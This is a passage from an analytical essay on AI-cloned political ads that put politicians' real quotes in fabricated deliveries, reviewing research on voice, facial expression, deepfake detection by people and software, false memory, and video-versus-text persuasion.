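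The video model may have even less information to work from. The test clips in *AudioLift* (2026), a paper on animating single images, include Petrus Christus's *Portrait of a Young Woman*, from about 1470, animated to a recording of someone speaking Swahili. The painting doesn't show how the sitter talked, so all of her movement comes from the software. *MegaAvatar* (2026) extends this to the body. A model predicts a sequence of poses from one image and a soundtrack, and those poses then guide the video. The soundtrack doesn't record how the speaker's hands moved, so the gestures can only be plausible guesses.

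*Avatar V* (2026) points out that a single image lacks a person's "talking rhythm" and "habitual expressions," so its system learns from video of them. Such a system could make an AI Schumer move much as the real one usually does. The fake would be more convincing but no more accurate about how he acted when he said the quoted words, because a man who often smiles when he talks may not have smiled at this reporter's question.

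### What the text leaves open

A printed quote leaves at least nine features of the performance open. The producer has to choose them, or accept whatever the software generates.

| Feature | What the choice can suggest |
|---|---|
| Stress | Stressing "us" in Schumer's line implies that somebody else is doing worse; stressing "every" does not |
| Pace | A slow speaker can seem to be savoring the words, and a fast one can seem rehearsed |
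| Pitch | A monotone suggests indifference, while a varied pitch suggests that the speaker cares |
| Expression | A grin, a wince and a blank face each give the sentence a different mood |
| Gaze | A speaker who looks into the lens seems to be addressing voters, even if he was really talking to a reporter |
| Dress | A blazer suggests a public appearance, and the AI Platner's bare chest suggests a man with his guard down |
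| Place | A flag or an office makes a casual post seem official |
| Audience | Laughter or applause implies that other people approved |
| Apparent date | A face of the politician's present age suggests that he holds the view today |

None of these has a neutral setting. A voice has to have some pitch, and a figure on screen has to look somewhere. CBS News reporters described Never Back Down's Trump clone as "stilted." The group may not have chosen that tone, but it was the one Iowans heard. A producer who generates several versions and releases one has also made a choice, even if the software created every version.

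Sometimes the source quote settles a few of the features. Trump's capitals on "ENDORSED" show where he wanted the stress. Talarico first said "God is non-binary" on the floor of the Texas House in 2021, so the place, audience and date are on record. The NRSC's video instead shows him in the present day, in front of a flag, with no visible audience.

Research on real politicians suggests that such background details can matter. Dumitrescu's *Nonverbal communication in politics* reviewed 82 articles, most from 2005 to 2015. In one study, being in a room with a flag on the wall activated people's nationalist attitudes. In another, pictures of candidates sitting behind a desk suggested competence. Neither result shows how the Texas flag behind the AI Talarico affected viewers. It may have had very little effect, since Texas politicians often appear in front of one.

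The evidence on audience reactions is more direct, because researchers changed the reaction and kept the speaker's remarks. Stewart, Dye and Senior (2024), in *Laughter and effective presidential leadership*, used a five-minute CBS news story about Ronald Reagan from the 1984 election. When they removed the strong laughter that followed his comments, participants rated him as less warm but no less competent. The producer of a synthetic video could easily make the same edit, and could also add laughter that never happened.

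### "Every day gets better for us" in three deliveries

Suppose a producer makes three versions of Schumer's line and changes only the performance.

In a flat delivery, Schumer speaks at an ordinary speed and an even pitch, stresses no particular word, and looks at the reporter with a neutral face. He sounds detached, like a campaign manager going over poll numbers, as if he believes the shutdown is helping his party and is reporting that as a fact about tactics. Listeners might dislike how unmoved he seems by federal workers missing their pay, but they would have no reason to think he was enjoying it.

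A rueful Schumer speaks more slowly and quietly. He pauses before "for us" and gives a small, tight smile that fades quickly. The pause separates Democrats from everybody else, so he seems to be admitting, uncomfortably, that his party gains while other people lose. He seems to wish it had won the advantage some other way.

A gloating Schumer stresses "better," draws out the sentence and grins into the camera. He seems to be enjoying the shutdown and to want his opponents to know it. A viewer could reasonably conclude that he would be sorry to see it end.

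All three versions match the Punchbowl text word for word and make the same factual claim, that the Democrats' position is improving daily. They differ in whether they show Schumer as indifferent, sorry or pleased, which is the main subject of the NRSC's ad.

The rest of Schumer's answer to Punchbowl is about tactics, which fits the flat version best and gives little support to the rueful one. It could also fit some gloating, but the gloating version blurs the difference between being pleased that a plan is working and being pleased that air traffic controllers are going unpaid.

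A sarcastic delivery would reverse the factual claim, so that the same six words meant things were getting worse for Democrats. Nothing in the article suggests that Schumer was being sarcastic, but readers can tell this only from his next sentences.

### What listeners learn from a voice

Writers tend to overlook how much of their tone is missing from the page. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) reported five experiments on email, which lacks gesture, emphasis and intonation. People tended to overestimate how effectively they could communicate by email. The last two experiments suggested that this is because writers have trouble setting aside their own perspective. They "hear" the sentence in the tone they intend and do not allow for a reader who hears it differently.

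These experiments are more relevant to the source quote than to the clone, because they concern what text fails to convey. They help explain how a politician can post something without noticing that its tone is unclear. A hostile reader may make a similar mistake, so Rodriguez of the NRSC, who called Schumer's comment "smug," may have sincerely heard smugness that isn't in the sentence. But Kruger and colleagues studied how people judge their own messages, so applying the result to an opponent's reading is speculative.

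In *The Sound of Intellect*, Schroeder and Epley (2015) tested how a voice affects people's opinion of the speaker. They asked 18 business students to pitch themselves to an employer, both aloud and in writing. Other people, mostly visitors to a Chicago museum, then played the employer. Each heard or read one pitch and rated the candidate's competence, thoughtfulness and intelligence against an average candidate's, from −5 to 5. The table gives the average of the three ratings.

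| Experiment | Whose voice | Evaluators | Rating when heard | Rating when read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The candidate's | 162 | 0.91 | −0.70 (transcript of the spoken pitch) |
| 2 | The candidate's | 218 | 1.12 | 0.35 (transcript), 0.31 (written pitch) |
| 3a | Four actors | 265 | 2.36 (women), 2.33 (men) | 1.37 (written pitch) |
| 3b | 18 museum visitors | 135 | 8.21 | 7.38 (written pitch) |

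The averages for 3b must come from a differently numbered scale, since 8.21 is too high for the original one. The gap between hearing and reading is still similar to the gap in 3a.

In Experiment 1, listeners thought more highly of the candidates than readers did, although both groups got exactly the same words. A third group watched the candidates on video and gave them 1.09, which was not significantly different from the rating for sound alone. At least for judging how well somebody thinks, adding the picture to the voice made almost no difference.

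Experiments 3a and 3b are the closest parallel to a voice clone, because people other than the author did the speaking. Listeners still judged the author by the performance, so a voice can change people's opinion of a writer who had no part in the recording. In 3b, listeners were also more willing to hire the candidate than people who had read the pitch, with average ratings of 7.85 and 6.74.

A voice made the job candidates seem more intelligent, but a deep-not-so-fake may not flatter its target in the same way. Schroeder and Epley had told the people reading aloud to speak with all the thoughts and emotions that the writer felt, and the makers of an attack ad have no reason to do the same for their target. In an earlier experiment, the two researchers asked some actors to put "little feeling or life" into a speech. Those actors spoke in a relatively monotone voice, and listeners rated them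 as less thoughtful and reasonable than actors who had spoken as if they were the real speaker. If a monotone clone has the same effect, Never Back Down's robotic Trump may have seemed less intelligent than the real Trump would have if he had read the same post aloud.

Every voice in these experiments was human. A good clone would plausibly work the same way, since variation in pitch was the strongest cue to thinking in the earlier experiments, and speech models can now produce it. Schroeder and Epley also cite research in which people attributed more thought and feeling to a machine when it had a human voice. The bigger difficulty in applying the results to political ads is that the evaluators had never heard of the candidates, whereas most people who saw the Schumer ad probably already had an opinion of him.

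### Expressions that do not fit the news

Job pitches don't show whether a speaker is enjoying somebody else's misfortune, and the face probably matters more for that kind of judgment. Dumitrescu found far more research on politicians' faces than on their voices. In one of the studies, viewers could accurately tell apart reassuring, neutral and threatening smiles on Barack Obama's face. Another found that viewers could perceive differences among several kinds of smile on Republican presidential candidates, including smiles of contempt. A producer who wants the AI Schumer to smile therefore has to choose a kind of smile or leave the choice to the software.

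Very small facial expressions can affect how viewers feel. Stewart, Waller and Schubert (2009), in *Presidential speechmaking style*, used the televised speech in which President George H. W. Bush announced in August 1990 that he was sending troops to the Persian Gulf after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Bush had briefly smiled, or done something like it, at several points in this grave speech. The researchers cut out seven of these expressions, each lasting no more than a second, and left the rest of the nearly 12-minute speech essentially unchanged. They randomly assigned 206 students to watch the original or the edited version, and had them rate their feelings before and after on a 100-millimeter scale.

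Average anger rose from 8.3 to 20.3 among students who saw the edited speech, but only from 8.3 to 13.4 among those who saw the original. Feelings of being threatened also rose more with the edited version, by 9.3 points compared with 3.1, but the two groups already differed on that measure before the speech, so the anger result is more trustworthy. The half-smiles seem to have softened Bush's message.

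The researchers also showed the seven expressions separately to 24 other students and found no clear pattern in the emotions they saw. People can apparently react to a facial detail without being able to say what it means. All of the AI Schumer's facial details are invented, including ones the producer may never have noticed. The experiment, though, used a real speaker and only removed expressions.

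Erik Bucy, a communication researcher, has studied leaders whose expressions do not suit the situation. Stewart and colleagues summarize his work as showing that such expressions violate viewers' expectations, more so in a crisis. Viewers then find a strongly positive expression, such as a big smile, less credible and trustworthy than a mild negative one. The Schumer ad has the same mismatch between its news clips and its closing grin, but the NRSC created it by choosing the clips and having software produce the grin.

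Bucy and Zijian Harrison Gong later tracked the eye movements of 54 people, with an average age of about 22, as they watched two-minute clips from the 2012 debates between Obama and Mitt Romney (Bucy, 2016, *The Visual Framing of U.S. Presidential Elections*). Each person saw two clips in which a candidate's behavior suited the exchange and two in which it did not. According to the National Communication Association's *When Nonverbal Behaviors Overshadow Substance in Presidential Debates* (2016), viewers looked at the candidate's face more often and for longer when the behavior did not fit. They also rated the candidate more harshly and remembered less of what the candidates had said.

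The memory result is awkward for the NRSC, which says it makes these ads so that voters can hear the target's own words. A conspicuous grin might leave viewers with a clear memory of Schumer's face and a vague one of his sentence. But the sentence is six words long and the ad plays it twice, so it is much harder to forget than two minutes of debate. The ill-fitting behavior that Gong and Bucy studied was also mostly evasive or submissive, such as looking away while an opponent attacked, which is different from gloating.

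In their focus groups, one participant complained that Obama "was kind of smirking" in the first debate, and others thought he seemed dismissive of Romney. Those viewers may have misread him, but they were reacting to an expression he really made in response to remarks he really heard. Viewers who think less of Schumer because of his grin are reacting to an expression that the NRSC chose or its software generated.

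## Do viewers mistake the fabricated delivery for real footage?

Many viewers probably do, although the best evidence comes from other kinds of fakes. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told Dale that the face and voice in the NRSC's Talarico video were "very good." Farid noticed a slight mismatch between sound and picture but otherwise found the video "hyper-realistic." He did not think most people would immediately know it was fake, though this was an expert's guess rather than a measurement of viewers' reactions.

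The question here is only whether viewers believe a camera recorded the politician saying these words. They can believe this even if they know where the words came from. For instance, a viewer could know that the Talarico ad quotes old tweets and still think Talarico himself read them on camera.

### Viewers who are not looking for a fake

Most experiments on deepfakes ask people to look for them, which makes participants more suspicious than someone scrolling through a phone. Amacher, Banner and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a June 2026 report from Utah Valley University. They told 632 people, a politically representative US sample, that the study was about how short videos change opinions. Participants said how they would vote on an invented ballot initiative about federal housing assistance. Each then watched one of four videos,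 in which a real or synthetic speaker argued for or against the initiative, answered the same questions again, and rated the speaker. The researchers then told them that the video might be a deepfake and asked what they thought.

Of the participants who watched a synthetic video, 58.7% said it was real, 16.4% said it was a deepfake, and the rest were unsure. Across all four videos, 56.5% of answers were "real" and 19.3% were "deepfake." If about half the participants saw a real video, about 54% of that half called it real and 22% called it a deepfake, which would mean the synthetic videos were judged real slightly more often than the real ones.

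People who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than people who knew nothing about them (40.5% and 41.9% correct). Confidence also seems to have made little difference. Among confident viewers of the synthetic videos, 58% were wrong and 16% were right, almost the same as in the whole group. Amacher and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the most confident viewers were the most likely to be wrong.

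The real and synthetic videos did not differ significantly in how much they changed opinions. This is limited evidence that they were equally persuasive, because the researchers measured the size of each change but not its direction. A shift against the speaker's argument counted the same as an equal shift toward it.

The study's conditions differ from those of an ad about Schumer. The initiative was invented, so participants had no public record of its supporters to compare with the speaker's argument, whereas many voters have heard Schumer talk for years. The Schumer and Talarico ads also had small AI labels. On the other hand, students made the study's synthetic videos with publicly available tools, and a national party committee can presumably do at least as well.

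A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a fake recording that circulated on social media in Sudan. Only 10.3% of the comments raised the use of AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it clashed with their politics, and in 16.4% of comments people accepted the recording but disputed the poster's interpretation of it. Some commenters may have suspected AI without mentioning it. Still, people can easily argue about what a recording means without asking whether it is real.

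### Older tests and newer fakes

Two large American studies found less reason to worry, but both used older fakes. Barari, Lucas and Munger ran experiments with 5,724 people in the fall of 2020 for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025). They put an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had recently run for president, into an imitation Facebook feed. The scandal deceived 42% of people who saw it as video, 44% who heard it as audio and 42% who read it as text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

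This is reassuring about invented scandals, because a lie was no more convincing in a video than in print, but it is less reassuring about real quotes. Someone who reads "Every day gets better for us" in an article is right to conclude that Schumer said it. Someone who watches the ad learns this too, but may also wrongly believe that he said it on camera with a grin. The article doesn't create an equivalent false belief, so the 42% for text is not a useful baseline here.

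*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 2,215 participants judged whether speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real or fake. In the first, participants were right 57% of the time when they read a transcript, not much better than guessing. They were right 64% of the time with silent video, 81% with audio alone and 86% with video and sound. They evidently relied more on how the presidents spoke than on what they said.

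The transcript of a deep-not-so-fake should help viewers even less, because the words are genuine. That leaves the performance as the main clue, and performances have improved. In a later experiment by Groh and colleagues, people caught 83% of the fakes voiced by actors and 72% of those voiced by 2023 text-to-speech software that the researchers had adapted to the two presidents' voices.

Early voice clones often had a robotic timbre or unnatural prosody, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). The stilted Trump voice in Never Back Down's 2023 ad was one such clone. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80%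 of the time. Another 300 listeners judged single clips as real or AI-generated, and correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

Those listeners found clones harder to identify when the speaker was reading a script than when giving an unscripted answer. This may help the NRSC's "dramatic reading" pass as real, because people expect someone reading old posts aloud to sound a bit unnatural and can attribute a stiff delivery to the reading. However, longer clips were easier to judge, and the AI Talarico talks for over a minute, while most clips in the experiment lasted only a few seconds.

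Listeners in other recent studies also had trouble recognizing AI voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance on excerpts from simulated scam calls, partly because they took pauses and emotion as signs of a human speaker. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to call clones human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but did not make them better at recognizing it.

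In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 young adults short video clips of public figures, including ten deepfakes from public sources such as YouTube. Participants caught 72% of the fakes. They were less accurate on the fakes than on the real clips, but almost equally confident on average.

The most relevant recent test of video comes from *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which used seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026 to generate clips of one person talking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. An estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities, watched these clips along with older fakes and real footage. All the clips were silent and five seconds long.

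| Test | What people judged | Fakes caught | Real clips recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | Presidents' speeches, fakes voiced by actors | 83% | 86% |
| Groh and colleagues | Presidents' speeches, fakes voiced by software | 72% | 86% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Short voice recordings | 61% | 67% |
| Chen and Goh | Clips of public figures, with sound | 72% | 79% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent clips, two sets of older fakes | 74.5% and 69.8% | 75.5% and 72.8% |
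| Shykula and colleagues | Silent clips, fakes from 2025–26 models | 52.6% | 76.0% |

The last two rows are the best evidence of improvement, since the same people judged both sets under the same conditions. Comparisons between studies are much rougher. The students' 52.6% is an average over very different models. They caught about three quarters of the fakes from two commercial systems, Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but only 25.2% of those that a version of the open model LTX 2.3 made by animating a still image. They called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they could hardly tell these animated stills from real footage.

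Campaigns have animated stills too, as in the Ossoff video and the second Spanberger one, but this does not guarantee a convincing result. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 viewers identified 79% of the clips animated from stills as AI-generated, more than for any other method. Those clips showed historical, film and nature scenes, and came partly from different models.

The students watched short, silent clips, so they had fewer cues than viewers of an ad would have, but knowing that their task was to find fakes helped them. The 52.6% is therefore hard to convert into a figure for an 85-second ad with sound. The lower detection rate in Utah is probably closer to the rate among viewers who haven't been told that a video might be fake.

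### Does it help to know the politician?

Barrington and colleagues caution that political speeches are unusual because most listeners already know the speaker's voice. This may partly explain why people did so well with Biden and Trump in Groh and colleagues' experiments. A voter who has watched hundreds of Schumer's press conferences might notice a gesture or a rhythm that isn't his.

Familiarity with the person did not help in two other experiments. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, showed people silent clips from an older collection of celebrity face swaps and from a set of their own. The participants accepted 26.7% of the manipulated clips as authentic, and 31.9% when the clips showed someone they knew well. The same participants recognized human look-alikes 95% of the time, because a look-alike's face differs from the real person's, while a deepfake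 copies it. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews tests of voice clones, including one in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew. They identified it correctly only 37% of the time, whereas most studies find accuracy of 60% to 80%.

Chen and Goh's results probably don't show whether knowing the person helped participants judge deepfakes. Asked which clues they had used, participants often named prior knowledge of the person or event, and Chen and Goh report 61% accuracy for that clue on deepfakes. But this figure seems to reflect how often participants used the clue, because they chose it in 237 of 390 judgments, which is also 61%. The accuracy figures for the other clues also match how often each was used.

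If familiarity does help, it probably protects Schumer more than the two candidates. Many voters were still forming an idea of how Talarico or Platner talked, and some may have heard the NRSC's version first.

### Why a real quote may be harder to catch

People often suspect a fake because they can't believe the person would say such a thing. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) tested this in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* with 601 Americans in July 2022. They made three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House, using the same footage and tone of voice. In the plausible one, she urged the two parties to come closer together, as the real Pelosi had done. In the other two, she attacked her own party or praised Republicans. To avoid arousing suspicion, the researchers simply asked participants to write down their thoughts about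 the video.

| Response | Plausible deepfake | Implausible deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted that it was authentic | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Felt sure that it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| Reason for doubt: it looked artificial | 15.6% | 41.8% |
| Reason for doubt: it did not fit Pelosi's views | 5.8% | 47.1% |

The fourth row is surprising because the implausible videos were not technically worse. Participants apparently examined the picture more critically once the words had made them suspicious. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, also found an effect of plausibility. Barari and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked people to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news videos. In that study, 21% correctly identified a fake Hillary Clinton making an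 uncontroversial point about a tax plan, while 89% identified a fake Trump announcing his resignation. The two clips may also have differed in quality.

None of these studies used words that the politician had really said. It is reasonable to infer that viewers would respond to real quotes as they did to the plausible Pelosi video, since real quotes match the person's record by definition. But opponents choose quotes for their shock value. Many Texans might have found "God is non-binary" an implausible thing for a Senate candidate to say, and some may have suspected the video for that reason.

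Such a viewer might then look up the quote. A search for Ossoff's line about only having seen a farm on Instagram would turn up reports that Collins's campaign had invented it, while a search for Talarico's line would turn up his own post. A viewer who found the post could easily conclude that the video was real too. Checking the words, which is normally good advice, would then strengthen the false belief. No experiment seems to have tested this either.

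Hameleers and colleagues also found that 40.0% of the participants who doubted the plausible video questioned Pelosi's sincerity. Some thought she was reading a script, and one wrote that she looked "a little weird, like she was saying this under duress." These people noticed something odd about the performance but blamed Pelosi for it. If the AI Schumer's grin looks slightly wrong, viewers may likewise decide that something is wrong with Schumer.

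Viewers who spot the fake can wrongly assume that the quote is fake too. Partisans already tend to reject inconvenient footage. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed a real clip of Barack Obama hinting at a postelection deal with Russia's president. A Democrat who notices the letters "AI" on the Schumer ad has more reason to doubt the six words in it, even though Schumer really said them.

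### Remembering footage that never existed

Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make the best deepfakes of Irish politicians he could with tools he found online. The stories were damaging, plausible and false. Each of 443 participants was given one of them as text, audio or video, between two true news stories, and said whether they remembered the events. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% falsely remembered the event after reading about it, 14% after the ordinary audio or video version, and 25% after a video the student made with a paid service. Murphy and colleagues stress that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text across all their measures.

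When the researchers asked whether any of the stories were false, 76% to 78% of participants picked out the fake one. But 33% also called a true story fake, so the question made some people too suspicious.

*Face/Off* summarizes one explanation for false memories, which is that people have to infer where a mental image came from and sometimes get it wrong. In a classic experiment, people who watched a film of a car accident were more likely to falsely report seeing broken glass if the questioner had said that the cars "smashed" into each other.

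A voter who can picture Schumer grinning and hear him say the line might in the same way infer, weeks later, that it came from the news. The genuine news clips in the ad would make that confusion easier. The Irish participants misremembered whole events, though, while this voter would remember a real quote and be mistaken only about having seen Schumer say it. A fact-check of the quote alone wouldn't correct that memory, because it would confirm that he said the words.

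### What detection software can do

Detection software is not yet a reliable substitute for human judgment. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips from sources such as the White House and the US Senate. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Published detectors scored between 0.448 and 0.781. When set to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, they caught at most 39% of the fakes.

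The researchers' own detector, Tau-Anchor, scored 0.941 and caught 78% at the same threshold. That is a large improvement, but false alarms would still be a problem wherever most footage is real. If a platform checked 1,000 political clips and 50 were synthetic, Tau-Anchor would catch about 39 of the fakes and wrongly flag nearly 50 real clips, so most of its warnings would be mistaken.

Tau-Anchor also scored only 0.715 on real official statements and matching fakes from the *DF26* collection. Someone can also fool a detector by altering a clip's pixels. Changes of at most one brightness level out of 256, which a viewer would not notice, hid nearly every fake from the detectors that lacked special protection. The same method made four published detectors flag nearly every real clip in the test as fake. Tau-Anchor was much harder to fool in both directions.

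Software and people fail on different clips. Some of the detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested did comparatively well on the animated stills that their students could not tell from real footage. A detector might therefore help a journalist with an unlabeled video, but it would add little for viewers of the Schumer ad, because it estimates whether AI made the picture, which the NRSC already admits in the ad's label.

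## Do the same words do more damage when voters see and hear them?

The same words probably do a little more damage when voters see and hear them, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. When the NRSC released its Schumer video, Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake* asked why the committee hadn't taken his quote out of context "the old fashioned way", by having someone read it in a scary voice. The right comparison is with an ad that printed Schumer's six words on the screen or had its narrator read them, since either would have quoted him just as accurately. The fabricated delivery is responsible only for the harm it adds beyond what those versions would have done.

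### The missing experiment

A researcher could measure the extra harm from seeing and hearing a quote with three versions of one ad, identical except for how they present the quote. One group of voters would read it on screen, a second would hear a narrator read it, and a third would watch a clone of the politician say it. The researcher would then ask voters what they thought of the politician, since the sponsor of an attack ad wants to change that opinion. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of adding a voice, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of making the politician seem to be the speaker.

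For a few quotes, such as Talarico's "God is non-binary", the researcher could add a fourth version with real footage. If a clone reading the post hurt him more than footage of his own speech did, the extra harm would come from the AI-generated performance.

No published experiment seems to have done any of this with a politician's real words. *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024) came fairly close. Its 829 participants received either a politician's authentic speech, as text or video, or a version forged to include radical right-wing populism, as text or a deepfake. No participant watched a deepfake of the authentic speech, which would have resembled the Schumer ad.

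It would not be hard to test this by keeping the words the same and changing only how they are presented. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) did so with a recorded educational video, replacing the presenter's face, voice, or both. But people watching a lesson have little reason to resent the presenter.

The rest of the evidence is indirect, because it comes either from real words in real footage or from invented words in fake footage.

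### Real videos and their transcripts

The best evidence on real footage comes from *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans in the spring of 2021. The first used 48 political ads, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. Each participant got three or four messages. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript of it, or get no information. The transcripts contained every spoken word and described the important visuals.

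After an ad in which Senator Bernie Sanders called for free public college, the researchers asked people how sure they were that Sanders had "actually said" this and, separately, whether they agreed that public college should be free. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Comparison | Political ads (4,266 people) | COVID-19 clips (3,343 people) |
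|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | Video against transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | Video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share the message | Video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with the message | Transcript against no information | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 would mean that the average viewer was more convinced than about 60% of readers, while an effect of 0.08 would lower that to only 53%. Across all 72 messages, video's largest effect on agreement was smaller than its smallest effect on belief.

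The effect on agreement is small, as the effects of political messages generally are. In the first experiment, reading an ad's transcript moved people by 0.07, and watching the ad instead moved them by another 0.08. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that as much as half of a video's persuasive effect comes from something other than the information in it.

The larger effect, on belief, is awkward for critics of the NRSC because a fake video can lead voters to believe something true. Some voters who read "Every day gets better for us" may doubt that Schumer said it, and a video would convince some of them that he did. They might also come to believe, falsely, that a camera recorded him saying it, and a single question about whether an event happened can't distinguish between the two beliefs.

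The harm to Schumer could be larger than the small effect on agreement suggests, because agreeing with a message is different from liking the speaker. The makers of a Sanders ad want viewers to agree with Sanders, whereas the NRSC wanted viewers to dislike Schumer. A viewer's opinion on tuition could stay the same while their opinion of Sanders changed a lot. In Schroeder and Epley's job-pitch experiments, evaluators rated the speaker instead of the argument, and hearing a voice clearly changed their ratings.

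Flugrath, the Democratic strategist, went further, arguing in The Bulwark that the Talarico ad might help its target. By staging a reading of his posts, he wrote, Republicans had made "a trailer for Talarico's core values", and a campaign should never help an opponent tell a strong moral story in his own words. The experiments partly support this, since people tended to move toward whatever a message argued, in either format. But the first experiment used professional ads whose makers wanted viewers to agree, while the NRSC picked five posts it expected Texans to dislike and added a mocking second voice. The ad may have pleased people who already liked Talarico, but it seems unlikely to win him many new supporters.

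The participants also had no choice about what they saw. On a phone, more people might stop for a video of Talarico talking than for a screenshot of an old post. In a 2023 dissertation, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, Wittenberg found that political videos on Facebook tended to attract more interest and attention than text-based news articles. But participants in an experiment showed no consistent preference for video when they chose what to read, watch or share. If the Facebook pattern applies to attack ads, a clone could do more damage overall by reaching more people, even if it barely changed the effect on each of them.

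All of these videos were genuine. The best comparison of text with AI-generated video is about foreign policy, not candidates. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) gave people an AI video, a long text, a long text with AI images, or a short text about the same kind of scenario. The video affected people's feelings and policy preferences no more than the plain long text did, and slightly less than the text with images, although the researchers had expected it to have the strongest effect.

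All three long versions had more effect than the short one. The Schumer ad puts six words inside 30 seconds of narration and news clips, so if it hurt him more than the quote in Punchbowl News did, the clips could easily be the reason. A fair test would put the same clips around the printed quote.

### Fake videos with invented words

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that video does extra harm. The experiment had 2,085 participants and used fakes that suggested an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos did substantial damage to people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, while text-only fakes did not. Videos made with ordinary editing did as much harm as deepfakes, so the damage did not depend on AI.

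This gap between text and video is probably smaller for real quotes. Someone who reads an unsupported claim about a scandal has good reason to doubt it, and a video seems to supply the missing proof. Schumer's quote didn't need such proof, because a news outlet had published it and he had not denied it. The text alone should therefore do more harm than Dan's fake texts did, which would leave less for a video to add.

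The politician in Dan's experiment was also fictitious, so participants had no earlier opinion of him. Most voters already had an opinion of Schumer. The result is probably more relevant to Talarico and Platner, whom many voters were only getting to know when the NRSC released its ads.

Other experiments with invented quotes have found smaller or less consistent differences between text and video. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) found that people considered audiovisual disinformation no more credible than the same content in text, much as Barari and colleagues had found with the Warren scandal. In the Irish study by Murphy and colleagues, the effect depended on the politician. The deepfakes of Mary Lou McDonald did not affect voting intentions. According to Hedrih, the best video deepfake of Simon Harris reduced people's desire to vote for him by 23%, and a version with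 sound alone reduced it by 31%, so at least for Harris, adding video to the voice did not increase the harm.

#### Harm from videos that people doubt

A video can apparently lower a politician's standing even when viewers find it hard to believe. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues showed this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Their experiment involved more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and ran in three stages over a week in 2021. Some participants watched a genuine political speech and others watched a deepfake voiced by an actor. The American deepfake had Nancy Pelosi sympathize with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch one had Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, deliver an extreme anti-immigrant monologue.

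Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that participants in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, but their opinions of the two politicians still fell. A fact-check made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. This conflicts with Dan's experiment, in which a fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. As Petrova describes them, the results are differences between group averages, so some of the damage may have come from the minority who did believe the videos.

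The study compared a deepfake with a real speech that used different words, so it does not show that video was worse than text. An American who heard the deepfaked Pelosi defend the rioters might also have thought less of her after only reading the same remarks. The deepfake combined false content with a fake delivery, and either could have caused the harm.

Two of the other results might not carry over to real quotes. The damage was worst among the politician's existing supporters, presumably because they were shocked to hear the opposite of what they expected. Talarico's supporters would be less shocked by his posts, since many of them knew his views and agreed. The damage had also largely faded by the end of the week. An invented speech by Pelosi soon competes with everything else people hear about her, but opponents can truthfully keep repeating a real quote. In Wittenberg's dissertation,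 genuine messages were still persuasive several days later, whether people had watched or read them. If a real-quote ad does lasting harm, much of it may come from the quote rather than the video.

#### Recycled words and invented words

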